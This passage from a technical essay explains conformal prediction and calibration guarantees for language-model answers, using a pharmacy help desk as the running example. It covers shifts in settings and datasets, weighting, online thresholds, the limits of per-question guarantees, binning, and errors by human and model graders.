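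For the main comparison, they always deployed the models at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, but calibrated them under each of the 12 combinations. The score was based on the model's probability for each option, and the coverage target was 90%. The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column and the averages for MobileActions are calculated from the results for individual models.

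| Benchmark | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst | Worst for any one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 44.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 70.8% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

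The 50.8% is an average across models, using each model's worst calibration setting. Chance can't explain the drop, because the calibration sets had at least 2,500 examples, and coverage typically varies by less than one percentage point with that many.

Changing the temperature can remove the correct answer from a conformal set. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and the second is correct. Its conformal score is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, which is below a threshold of 0.75, so the set includes it. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The correct option's score rises to 0.80, and it drops out of the set, even though the model ranks the options in the same order and is as accurate as before.

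When the model already gives the correct option the highest probability, a lower temperature raises that probability further, and coverage can go up. This probably explains part of the difference between benchmarks, since the models often answer MMLU-Pro questions incorrectly. On DBpedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.6% coverage with different settings, which is above the target.

A temperature of 0.5 was also the most sensitive case. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's averages over all four deployment temperatures at 4 bits, coverage on MMLU-Pro when calibration and deployment settings differed was 84.2% on average and 71.9% at worst. They conclude that changing either temperature or precision alone is enough to lower coverage. Their averages don't separate the two effects, because each average fixes one setting in deployment but lets both vary in calibration. A move from 2.0 to 0.5 is larger than most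 companies would make, so a typical adjustment may do less harm. But the size and even the direction of the effect varied so much between models and benchmarks that a desk could not predict it for its own system.

### Thresholds moved to another dataset

Kotte changed the questions instead of the settings. Kotte set thresholds for finding names in newswire text and applied them to social media posts or Wikipedia, then set others on TriviaQA and applied them to NQ Open, whose questions people had typed into Google. Testing four to six models on each pair of datasets gave 16 transfers, and 14 of them missed the 10% target for errors among the answers given.

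In the other two, the system answered almost nothing. The thresholds still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-14B would have been wrong on 75% of NQ Open questions if it had answered them all, and it was wrong on 44% of those it did answer, which is still far above 10%.

Base risk on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so any method that met the target would have had to decline at least 33% to 82% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The results are weaker evidence about valid guarantees, because most of the transferred thresholds probably had no valid bound to begin with. In the main experiments, Kotte found almost no threshold that could be certified at 10% on tasks like these, even without a change of dataset.

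A milder test kept each dataset but split it in its original order, for example by publication date, instead of at random. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 settings. These results come from the original run, so the unordered search for thresholds may have caused some of the failures.

### A worst case for unfamiliar questions

If the desk knows how much of its traffic is unfamiliar, it can limit the damage without knowing anything else about those questions. Suppose conformal sets miss the correct answer on 5% of familiar questions, and 10% of traffic is of a kind that the calibration set never contained. In the worst case the sets miss on every unfamiliar question:

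$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.145.$$

Total miscoverage can therefore reach 14.5%. A stricter threshold can't guarantee 5%, because the unfamiliar questions alone may contribute 10%. If only 2% of traffic were unfamiliar, the desk could still promise 5% overall by aiming for about 3.1% miscoverage on the rest.

The error rate among the answers given can be worse. If the desk answers 60% of familiar questions and all the unfamiliar ones, unfamiliar questions make up 15.6% of its answers. If 5% of the familiar answers and all the unfamiliar ones are wrong, the selective risk is 19.8%. The desk avoids the errors on unfamiliar questions if it can recognise those questions and send them to the pharmacist.

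### Weighting by the new mix of questions

Several methods restore some form of bound after a change, and each replaces exchangeability with another assumption. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration example by the frequency of its question in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the old, so the kinds of question that have become more common count for more.

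Suppose the desk's traffic shifts, as in the example of stated confidence, from 80% storage and 20% dose questions to half of each. Each storage example gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each dose example $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The desk sorts the calibration scores as before but sets the threshold where the examples at or below it make up 90% of the total weight. If the old threshold covers 95% of storage questions and 70% of dose questions, its coverage drops to 82.5% on the new traffic, as accuracy did in that example. The new threshold is higher and might cover 98% of storage questions and 82% of dose questions, for an average of 90%.

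The new question also has a weight. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the question's weight exceeds 10% of the total, the method has to return every possible answer.

The desk no longer has to assume that the mix of questions stays the same, but it must know the ratio of each question's new frequency to its old one, and assume that the link from question to correct answer is unchanged. The ratio is easy to estimate for two broad categories but hard to estimate for every possible wording, even with many unlabelled questions. Nobody asked about doses for dogs in March, so no weight can make up for the missing examples. When a manufacturer shortens a shelf life, the correct answer to the same question changes, so the assumption about the link fails.

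The desk can't tell from unlabelled questions whether the link has changed, as the lactose tablet example showed. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a related weighting for the case where the mix of correct answers has changed but the questions that go with each answer have not. The desk must choose between the two weightings, and it has no guarantee if it chooses the wrong one.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage when the test data resembled the labelled examples and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of test data. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%, but the researchers knew the exact ratio to use because they had created the change themselves.

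Coverage also varied more from split to split, because unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

For 800 storage examples and 200 dose examples, the rule of thumb gives 640 effective examples instead of 1,000. A bound for one particular calibration set can weaken far more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the ratio is about 21 for a few inputs and 0.99 for the rest. At the desk, these ratios would arise if one product rose from 0.05% to 1.05% of the questions. The rule of thumb gives about 830 effective examples out of 1,000, but a bound that scales with the largest ratio reduces them to about 48.

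### Limiting the distance between old and new

A desk that can't work out the ratio might still believe that the change is small. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, turn that belief into a bound. They measure change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Each calibration example $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which the desk fixes in advance. Then

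$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the full sequence of examples and the same sequence after the new example and example $i$ have changed places. Under exchangeability a swap makes no difference, so every $d_i$ is zero. The bound covers dependent examples as well as drifting ones. If the examples are independent and example $i$ comes from a distribution at distance $t_i$ from the current one, then $d_i$ is at most $2t_i - t_i^2$.

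Suppose the desk has 100 labelled examples from each of the past ten weeks, and the distribution moves by one percentage point a week. With equal weights, coverage may fall short of the target by up to 10.6 points. If the weights halve with each week of age, the shortfall is at most 3.9 points, but the 1,000 examples then count as only about 300. According to *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), unequal weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage if the examples are in fact exchangeable.

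In a test on electricity use in Australia, coverage fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch with ordinary conformal prediction but stayed close to 90% with the weighted version.

To use the bound, the desk has to assume a limit on the distance, because it cannot measure the distance from unlabelled questions. The distributions include the correct answers, so a changed shelf life adds to the distance even if customers ask the same questions as before. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that uses only the scores of the correct answers. This helps when the change doesn't affect those scores, but computing them still requires labels.

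The bound can also be loose. If 10% of traffic is of a completely new kind, the distance is 10% and the formula permits a loss of 19 points. The direct count above gave a loss of 9.5 points for a 5% target, because it used the exact form of the change.

### Adjusting the threshold as marks arrive

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about how the questions change. It compares the coverage achieved so far with the target and corrects the threshold as it goes along. A version for the help desk could update the threshold $\lambda$ after every question:

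$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the desk gave a wrong answer and 0 if it gave a right one or declined. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0095, and anything else lowers it by 0.0005. Adding up $T$ updates and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t e_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\gamma T}.$$

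If the threshold stays between 0 and 1 without being clipped at either end, the share of all questions answered wrongly is within 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 questions, and within 1 point after 10,000. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sequence of questions.

In exchange, the desk needs someone to mark each answer before the next question arrives, or soon afterwards. The method also controls only the long-run average of the joint rate. Five hundred errors in 10,000 questions would meet the target even if all of them came in the week after a recall.

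Kotte tried an online rule on the 16 transfers and again found 14 failures, whatever the step size. This is weak evidence about online adjustment, because the printed rule has its sign reversed and so lowers the threshold after an error. Such a rule would tend to push the threshold to one extreme, and the results are consistent with that. Eight of the 16 runs declined 10% of questions or fewer, and five declined 75% or more. However, the same rule had only one failure in 25 when Kotte divided the datasets in order, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

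Kotte also proves that if questions may change in any way, a system that sees marks only for the answers it gives cannot guarantee its selective risk at any useful level of confidence unless it never answers. Before its first answer, it has no marks from the new questions, and that answer may be wrong.

A system that is also told whether the answers it withholds are correct can wait until it has enough evidence before it releases any. At the desk, this would mean that a pharmacist checks even the answers that no customer sees. Kotte's version of such a system never violated the target on the 16 transfers, apparently because it certified no answers there. On easier streams it answered 65% to 97% of questions.

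### Preparing for a list of settings

For changes of temperature or precision, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest a simpler remedy. The desk lists every combination of settings it might use, calibrates a threshold for each, and deploys the largest threshold. A larger threshold can only add answers to a set, so each set includes every answer that the threshold for the actual settings would have included. Coverage is then at least 90% under every combination on the list.

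The new assumption is that the list is complete and that, for each combination, the calibration examples and new questions are exchangeable. On MMLU-Pro, the remedy restored average coverage to about 92%, with sets that contained 7.5 options on average, out of ten for most questions. The sets averaged 7.1 options even when the settings matched, so these small models were of little use on that benchmark. On DBpedia-14, the average set for Gemma-2-2B grew from 3.5 topics to 6.0.

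Calibrating on a mixture of examples from all 12 combinations guarantees coverage for a service that switches between them in the same proportions, but not for one that uses a single combination. With deployment fixed at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 68.6%.

If the desk's staff know the new settings, they can avoid this by running the 1,000 calibration questions again with those settings. The old labels still apply to multiple-choice questions, because the correct option is the same. For free-text questions, the pharmacist has to grade any answer that has changed.

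### What monitoring can detect without labels

Several of the six changes leave traces that software can find without knowing any correct answers:

| Change | Trace in unlabelled data |
|---|---|
| New kinds of question | Unfamiliar product names, a different share of questions declined |
| Changed facts | None |
| New model, prompt or settings | Different scores for the same questions |
| Near-duplicates | Very similar texts in the calibration set |
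| Rewording | Several similar questions from one customer |
| Tasks with several steps | Later inputs unlike those in the calibration set |

Suppose 60% of 1,000 questions passed the threshold in March and 54% of 1,000 pass in April. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction less than 1% of the time, so something has probably changed. Barber and colleagues mention formal versions of this check that use conformal methods to test exchangeability as data arrive and to find when it failed. These tests can signal a change, but they don't provide a valid bound for the questions that follow.

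Software can sometimes identify the change as well. Doula and Mühlhäuser computed each new set's size under the threshold for each of the 12 combinations, and trained a small classifier to infer the settings from those sizes. The system then used the largest threshold among the plausible combinations. Coverage recovered, but the sets on MMLU-Pro grew to about 8.6 options because the method divided its 10% error allowance between inferring the settings and covering the answer. It also needed labelled examples from every combination in advance.

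Developers can't tell from a visible change whether errors have become more or less common. In the mismatched runs on MMLU-Pro, the average set held about 4.0 options instead of 7.1. A developer who watched only set size would have seen an improvement, even though coverage fell from about 90% to 64%.

To detect a rise in errors, the desk has to keep marking some of its answers. Suppose a pharmacist checks 100 randomly chosen answers each week and raises an alarm at ten or more errors. If the true error rate is 5%, a false alarm occurs in about 3% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 14.5%, the alarm sounds in more than nine weeks out of ten. A smaller rise, to 7%, would go undetected in most weeks, and the desk would have to mark more answers or pool several weeks to catch it.

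## Average guarantees and single questions

Suppose that nothing has changed since March, so the desk's guarantee of 90% coverage still holds. A parent asks how much of a fever syrup to give a baby, and the desk returns a set of possible doses. The parent might conclude that this set has a 90% chance of containing the right dose. That doesn't follow, because the 90% is an average over everything customers ask. If 5% of questions concern doses for infants, the average could look like this:

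| Questions | Share of traffic | Coverage | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant doses | 5% | 14% | 0.7 points |
| Everything else | 95% | 94% | 89.3 points |
| All questions | 100% | 90% | 90.0 points |

The average guarantee holds even though the sets for questions about infant doses miss the right answer 86% of the time. A group that makes up 10% of traffic or less could even have no coverage. A limit on selective risk has the same weakness.

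Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured a milder case with a spam filter calibrated to miss the correct label for 5% of messages. Across eight random splits of the data, the filter missed the correct label for an average of 9.06% of spam and 3.64% of ordinary email.

A preference for small sets can make coverage more uneven. In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), Lei and Wasserman illustrate this by predicting a second measurement from an unrelated first one, where each follows a standard bell curve. Since the first is uninformative, a sensible method would return the same interval every time. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc of radius about 2.15. When the first measurement is 0, the slice through the disc contains the second 97% of the time. When the first is beyond 2.15 in either direction, which happens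 about 3% of the time, the slice is empty.

### Why a sample cannot vouch for each question

The parent would like a conditional guarantee, which in its strictest form requires

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer} \mid \text{the question is } x) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for practically every question $x$, whatever the distribution of questions and answers. Vovk proves that if questions never repeat exactly, a method can achieve this only by including every possible answer, right or wrong, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With four options and a 90% target, the sets must then contain at least 3.6 options on average. The random score in the earlier eye-drop example produced sets of exactly that size, so a method that meets this requirement can't return smaller sets than a worthless score does.

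The proof uses two worlds again, this time with marked answers:

1. Suppose that, for some question about an ointment, the method includes "two weeks" in only 80% of draws of the 999 calibration examples.
2. Take a group of questions that the method treats in the same way and that together make up one in a million questions. The 999 examples contain none of them with a probability of about 99.9%.
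3. Imagine a second world that differs only in that "two weeks" is the right answer to every question in this group.
4. The calibration examples are the same in both worlds about 99.9% of the time, so in the second world the method includes "two weeks" in at most about 80.1% of draws.
5. Since "two weeks" is now the right answer, coverage for this group is at most 80.1%, and the method breaks its 90% guarantee.

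The same reasoning applies to any answer and any figure below 90%, because we can always choose a rarer group. Marks rule out the possibility that most answers are wrong, but the answers to a few unseen questions could still be wrong.

Lei and Wasserman prove the corresponding result for numerical predictions, where the intervals must be infinitely long. In *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, Medarametla and Candès (2021) find that intervals for only the median outcome for each input can be finite, but more data can't shrink them below a certain length.

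Under these theorems, a good score might still come close to 90% coverage on nearly every question, but the desk can't prove it from a sample without a further assumption. Lei and Wasserman assume smoothness, which means roughly that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. Under this and some technical conditions, their method's coverage approaches the target at every input as the amount of data grows. Smoothness is plausible for blood pressure as a function of age, but less so for text. "How long do the drops keep?" and "How long do the drops keep unopened?" differ by one word, but the right answers could be four weeks and two years.

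### The price of protecting every large group

The desk might accept poor coverage for very rare kinds of question if every larger group got 90% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) studies this relaxed requirement. It uses $\delta$, which is not a failure probability here, for the smallest share of traffic that a protected group can have.

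A crude solution is to aim for average coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. If a group with share $\delta$ had a miss rate above $\alpha$, that group alone would push the average miss rate above $\alpha\delta$. To protect every group with at least 5% of traffic at the 90% level, the desk would need average coverage of

$$1 - 0.10 \times 0.05 = 99.5\%.$$

With 999 calibration examples, the threshold would be the 995th smallest score instead of the 900th. A few of the hardest questions would determine that threshold, and the sets would usually be much larger.

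Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better when questions never repeat. The only possible improvement comes from returning an empty set at random some of the time.

The requirement is hard to meet because it protects every possible group, including one that consists mostly of the method's own failures. Suppose each question has one right answer and the threshold is fixed. Suppose also that one group contains every question whose set misses the right answer, plus other questions if they are needed to bring the group up to 5% of traffic. At most 10% of this group may be misses, so misses can make up at most 0.5% of all traffic.

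Limiting the protected groups to clusters of similar questions may not help much. Software usually represents a text as a list of numbers, which gives each question a position in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the desk wants to protect every ball in this space that holds at least 5% of traffic. According to a theorem in the same paper, with 999 labelled examples and at least 1,999 dimensions, this can be as hard as protecting every group. The theorem assumes that positions have a continuous distribution and that the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. Such guarantees become practical with few dimensions and many more labelled examples.

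### Questions that occasionally repeat

Strictly speaking, the impossibility theorems don't cover text, because there are only finitely many messages of a given length and any could occur twice. If customers could only choose from a menu of 50 questions, the desk could treat each question separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with finitely many inputs, confidence intervals for the average outcome at each input shrink towards zero width as the data grow, without any assumption about the distribution.

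When questions repeat but do not come from a short menu, the number of distinct questions matters. In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) analyse intervals for the probability of a right answer to a given question, rather than sets of answers. Let $M$ be the number of distinct questions that make up most of the traffic, and $n$ the number of marked examples. They find that narrow intervals are possible only if $M$ is much smaller than $n^2$, and that the best achievable width is then roughly proportional to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$.

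The square appears because the information comes from pairs of identical questions. A sample of 1,000 questions contains 499,500 pairs. If customers ask 10,000 different questions equally often, about 50 pairs match. With 100 million different questions, the expected number of matches is 0.005.

Matches are necessary to distinguish two possibilities. The model may have a 70% chance of being right on every question, or it may always be right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. If no question repeats, both produce the same pattern of marks. When a question comes up twice, the two marks agree 58% of the time in the first case ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$) and 100% of the time in the second.

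$M$ can exceed $n$, so the desk can get fairly narrow intervals even though its sample lacks most of the questions. But these intervals hold only on average over questions. Lee and Barber prove that the lower limit on width stays the same even if the desk knows exactly how often customers ask each question, so collecting unmarked questions doesn't help.

The number of distinct questions the desk receives depends on how customers phrase them. Questions about a thousand products, with different ages, symptoms and spelling mistakes, could easily number more than a million. Grouping rewordings would reduce that number, but the desk would then get a probability for each group rather than for each wording.

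### Calibration one bin at a time

Calibrated scores have the same problem. To check that 80% of the answers with a score of exactly 0.8 are right, the desk needs several marked answers with that score. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that without assumptions about the distribution, even unlimited data can guarantee calibration only if the score takes at most countably many values, meaning values that one could put in a possibly infinite list.

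The share of ten replies that match the main answer meets this condition, because it can take only ten values. A score that can be any number between 0 and 1 doesn't. Developers often correct such a score by fitting a smooth curve to labelled answers, such as by temperature scaling. The curve might turn 0.83 into 0.79, but it keeps different scores different, so it never creates a group of answers with the same score to count.

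Gupta and colleagues prove that no one-to-one rescaling of this kind can guarantee calibration for every distribution, and conjecture the same for other smooth curves with a fixed number of parameters. They also study 90% confidence intervals for the accuracy at each value of such a score. If these intervals are valid for every distribution, then for some distribution their average width is at least 40 percentage points, however many marks there are. Rescaling may still work well in practice, but the desk would have to assume that the true relation between score and accuracy has roughly the shape of the fitted curve.

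Binning removes the need for that assumption. The desk divides the scores into ranges, then replaces every score in a range by the observed accuracy there. Suppose 200 marked answers have scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and 164 of them are right. The new score for this bin is 82%. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions, gives a 95% margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 200}} \approx 0.096,$$

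so the true accuracy in the bin is between about 72% and 92%. For a statement about ten such bins at once, the range widens to about 70% to 94%. The exact binomial method gives 76% to 87% for the single bin. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Gupta and colleagues use, gives a wider range here but a narrower one in large bins where nearly every answer is right.

The desk must set the bin boundaries without using the 200 marks. Gupta and colleagues recommend using a separate part of the data to set them so that each bin holds about the same number of answers. If the bins are uneven, some may hold too few answers for a useful interval.

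The 82% is an average over the bin, as the 90% was over all traffic. The 200 answers might break down like this:

| Answers with scores from 0.8 to 0.9 | Marked | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Doses | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 164 | 82% |

The binned score is calibrated to within its margin, but it badly misleads anyone who asks about a dose. Gupta and colleagues show that a score is perfectly calibrated exactly when it equals the average accuracy within each group of some grouping of the questions. The grouping can range from a single group of all questions, where the score is the model's overall accuracy, to a separate group for each question, where the score is the true probability that the model answers that question correctly. Calibration alone doesn't determine which grouping a score reflects.

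### Groups named in advance

A desk that cares about doses can put them in a separate group before it looks at any marks. Vovk's version of conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each category, using only that category's calibration examples. The usual ranking argument then applies within each category.

The category can even be the correct label, although nobody knows that label for a new message. The spam filter tests "spam" against the messages marked as spam and "email" against those marked as email, and keeps each label that passes. With this change, the filter missed the correct label for 5.15% of spam and 5.10% of ordinary email, where the error rate had been 3.64%. The share of messages that received both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%.

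Group guarantees also hold when the mix of groups changes, as long as the questions within each group stay the same. If coverage is 90% for storage questions and 90% for dose questions, it is 90% for any mixture of the two.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes more labelled data. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples. A random sample of 1,000 questions contains only about 50 on infant doses, and with 50 examples the coverage typically varies by about four percentage points from one calibration set to another. The desk can select more infant questions by topic for the pharmacist to mark, because each threshold depends only on its own group. But 20 product types and five age groups make 100 combinations, which would require 10,000 marked questions at 100 per combination.

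#### Overlapping groups

A question about eye drops for an infant belongs to a product group and an age group. Barber and colleagues analyse one remedy, which is to compute a threshold for each group and use the largest that applies. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) instead give each group an adjustment and add up the adjustments that apply to a question. They apply this method to deleting doubtful claims, where each calibration answer has its own lowest safe threshold.

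To fit the adjustments for a 90% target, the method minimizes a total penalty, which adds 0.9 for each unit by which the fitted threshold is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. Raising a group's adjustment slightly reduces the penalty if the threshold is too low for more than 10% of the group's answers, and lowering it slightly reduces the penalty if the threshold is too low for fewer than 10%. The best fit therefore leaves the threshold too low for about 10% of the answers in every group. The full method also includes the new question in the fit, with a provisional value for its unknown safe threshold, so that the guarantee is exact with a finite sample.

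With 20 product types and five age groups, the desk would fit about 25 adjustments instead of 100 separate thresholds. It would then have a 90% guarantee for questions about eye drops and another for questions about infants, but none for questions about eye drops for infants.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on 8,516 short biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now long out of date. They allowed up to three false claims per biography and grouped the subjects by how often people had viewed their Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold, coverage varied with the subject's popularity. With group adjustments, coverage was close to the target in every group, because the method kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. The least-viewed group most needed its own adjustment but had the least data, with only 1.5% of the biographies, or about 88 of 5,890 calibration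 examples.

They also let the promised level vary from question to question. For a question about the shingles vaccine, meeting a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed almost all of it to stay. Across a set of medical questions, the promised levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. A pharmacist may well reject an answer with a 63% guarantee, but the number is still more informative than an empty reply.

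Their guarantee for these varying levels is close to multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness that requires a score to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Formally, multicalibration applies to the particular calibration set in use, while their guarantee is an average over calibration sets. To estimate accuracy separately in every bin and group, with ten bins, 20 groups and 200 marks for each combination, the desk would need 40,000 marks, or somewhat fewer if the groups overlap.

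Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a method that doesn't need a short list of groups. It takes the miss rate in the neighbourhood of each question and limits the root mean square of these rates, which gives more weight to high miss rates than an ordinary average does. If the limit is 10%, neighbourhoods where the sets miss at least half the time can make up at most $(0.1/0.5)^2 = 4\%$ of traffic, compared with 20% under an ordinary average of 10%. A particular customer still can't learn from the method whether their question is among the 4%.

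### What a probability for one answer refers to

Once the desk has told the parent "2.5 ml", the answer is either right or wrong. A frequency such as 82% comes from a class of answers that this one belongs to, and it belongs to many. Suppose its score is 0.85:

| Class | Share right |
|---|---|
| Answers with scores from 0.8 to 0.9 | 82% |
| Answers about doses with scores from 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
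| This answer alone | 0% or 100% |

Philosophers call the choice among these classes the reference-class problem. The natural rule of using the narrowest class with enough data does not always settle the choice, because "answers about infants" and "answers about syrups" overlap without either containing the other, and their accuracies may differ. The class of answers about syrups for infants is narrower than both, but it may have only two marked answers.

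On the frequentist reading, a probability is a long-run frequency. The 90% then describes the desk's procedure over many calibration sets and questions, and a single fixed answer has a probability of either 0 or 1 of being correct. An advantage of this reading is that a pharmacist can test the 90% by marking more answers, without any opinion about a particular drug. But the parent wants to know about one dose, and to apply the 90% to it, the parent must judge that nothing relevant distinguishes this question from the others.

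Sometimes the set itself shows that this judgement is wrong. In Vovk's first experiment, an average of 0.95% of messages received an empty set, which can't contain the correct label even though the procedure's target coverage is 95%. A set with both labels is certain to contain the correct one.

On the Bayesian reading, a probability is a degree of belief given the evidence, so a fixed answer can have a 30% probability of being correct until someone looks it up. The evidence can include the score, the topic and a recent change to the leaflet. Suppose the desk has marked two answers about infant doses of this syrup and both were wrong. Accuracy in this narrow class is 0%, but hardly anyone would trust that figure. A Bayesian could start from the 30% accuracy for doses in general and give it the weight of ten earlier answers, three right and seven wrong. With the two new marks, the estimate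 is $3/12 = 25\%$. If the 30% has the weight of only two earlier answers, the estimate is $0.6/4 = 15\%$.

Two marks aren't enough to determine which weight is better. Choosing a weight requires a judgement about how informative other doses are about this one, which is the reference class problem again. The impossibility theorems don't rule out such an estimate, because they apply to methods that must work for every distribution, while a Bayesian relies on a prior. As with averaging over several models, the estimate is calibrated on average if the truth is drawn from that prior.

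Frequentists and Bayesians can both accept the statement "of 40 marked answers about doses with scores in this range, 12 were right". A frequentist may add a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy in that class, about 17% to 47%. A Bayesian may use the count to estimate the probability that the next answer is right. Either way, the desk has good reason to send the parent's question to the pharmacist, and the 90% figure would not have shown that.

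## What the labels count as correct

When the desk reports that 12 of 40 answers were right, it is counting the answers the pharmacist marked right. Every bound so far limits how often the grader marks an answer wrong, and the proofs still hold if the grader is mistaken. A pharmacist using an outdated leaflet will mark "four weeks" right for drops that now keep for two. The desk could then certify a 5% error rate for answers that are wrong far more often.

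A short argument connects the verdict to the truth. The grader either rejects or passes each truly wrong answer, so

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{share marked wrong} + \text{share wrong but passed}.$$

If the desk has certified that the grader marks at most 5% of the desk's answers wrong, and another 4% are wrong but the grader marks them right, the true error rate is at most 9%. It may be lower, because the grader may have marked some right answers wrong. Those mistakes never make the bound too low, but they make a target harder to certify, so the desk has to decline more questions.

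The 4% is a share of all the answers given. If the desk instead knows that the grader passes a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers, then the grader rejects the other $1-f$ of them, so with a certified rate $c$ the true error rate is at most $c/(1-f)$. For $c = 5\%$ and $f = 30\%$, this bound is 7.1%.

Either figure requires a more careful check. Suppose a senior pharmacist looks up 300 randomly chosen answers that the grader passed and finds six wrong. The 95% upper limit on the share of passed answers that are wrong is about 3.9%. This limit and the certified 5% each have a 5% chance of failing, so the desk can have only 90% confidence in their sum. The 300 answers must also come from those above the desk's threshold. The model's most confident mistakes may look the most plausible to a grader, so a check on all answers could understate the error rate above the threshold.

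### String matching, experts and model graders

The grader that needs the least computation compares the answer with a reference answer as text. Exact matching rejects "28 days" when the reference is "four weeks", a safe error because it marks a correct answer wrong. Looser matching can accept a wrong answer. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. "Two weeks after opening" and "four weeks after opening" share three of their four words, so they score 0.75. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025), a method that returns sets of sampled answers, counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.3.

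They also tried three other graders: a sentence-similarity score, a classifier that checks whether the answer and reference imply each other, and a small language model that compares the two and outputs "Correct" or "Wrong". The method's bound held on the test questions under all four graders. This is weak evidence that the graders are accurate, because each one graded both the calibration and test questions. With the same settings on TriviaQA, the sets from one model, OpenChat-3.5, lacked a correct answer for 5.7% of questions when graded by ROUGE-L, 9.4% by the classifier and 4.8% by the small language model. Part of this spread comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set separately for each grader.

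Experts can recognise a correct answer in any wording and look up a doubtful one, but they make mistakes. Suppose two pharmacists mark the same 500 answers without conferring and disagree on 6% of them. If every answer is either right or wrong, one of them is mistaken each time they disagree, so their error rates average at least 3%. The average could be much higher, because both may be wrong where they agree, for example if they rely on the same outdated leaflet.

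Language models are the usual choice for large numbers of answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured two of them, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on answers that two smaller models gave to MMLU-Pro questions. The measure is Youden's $J$, the share of right answers that the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a $J$ of 0. A judge with a given $J$ rejects at least that fraction of the wrong answers, so the true error rate behind a certified 5% is at most $5\%/J$. The limits in the table follow from this formula:

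| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma 3's answers | Limit | $J$ on Qwen 2.5's answers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 13% | 0.52 | 10% |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 8% | 0.67 | 7% |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 53% | 0.38 | 13% |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 28% | 0.53 | 9% |

The 95% interval for the lowest $J$ includes zero, so even 53% may be too low. The judges probably had no answer key, since comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key is nearly trivial. Stronger models would probably do better, as would a judge that can read the leaflet. But a desk that grades with a model still has to measure $J$, or the share of wrong answers the model marks correct, on its own questions.

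### Correcting automatic marks with human ones

If the desk knows how often a judge errs in each direction, it can correct the judge's overall figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, this judge passes

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

of them. Solving the same equation for the accuracy recovers the true figure:

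$$\frac{0.78 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 80\%.$$

The denominator is $J$, so an error of one percentage point in the 78% becomes an error of 1.7 points in the result. With the lowest $J$ in the table, the same error would become more than ten points.

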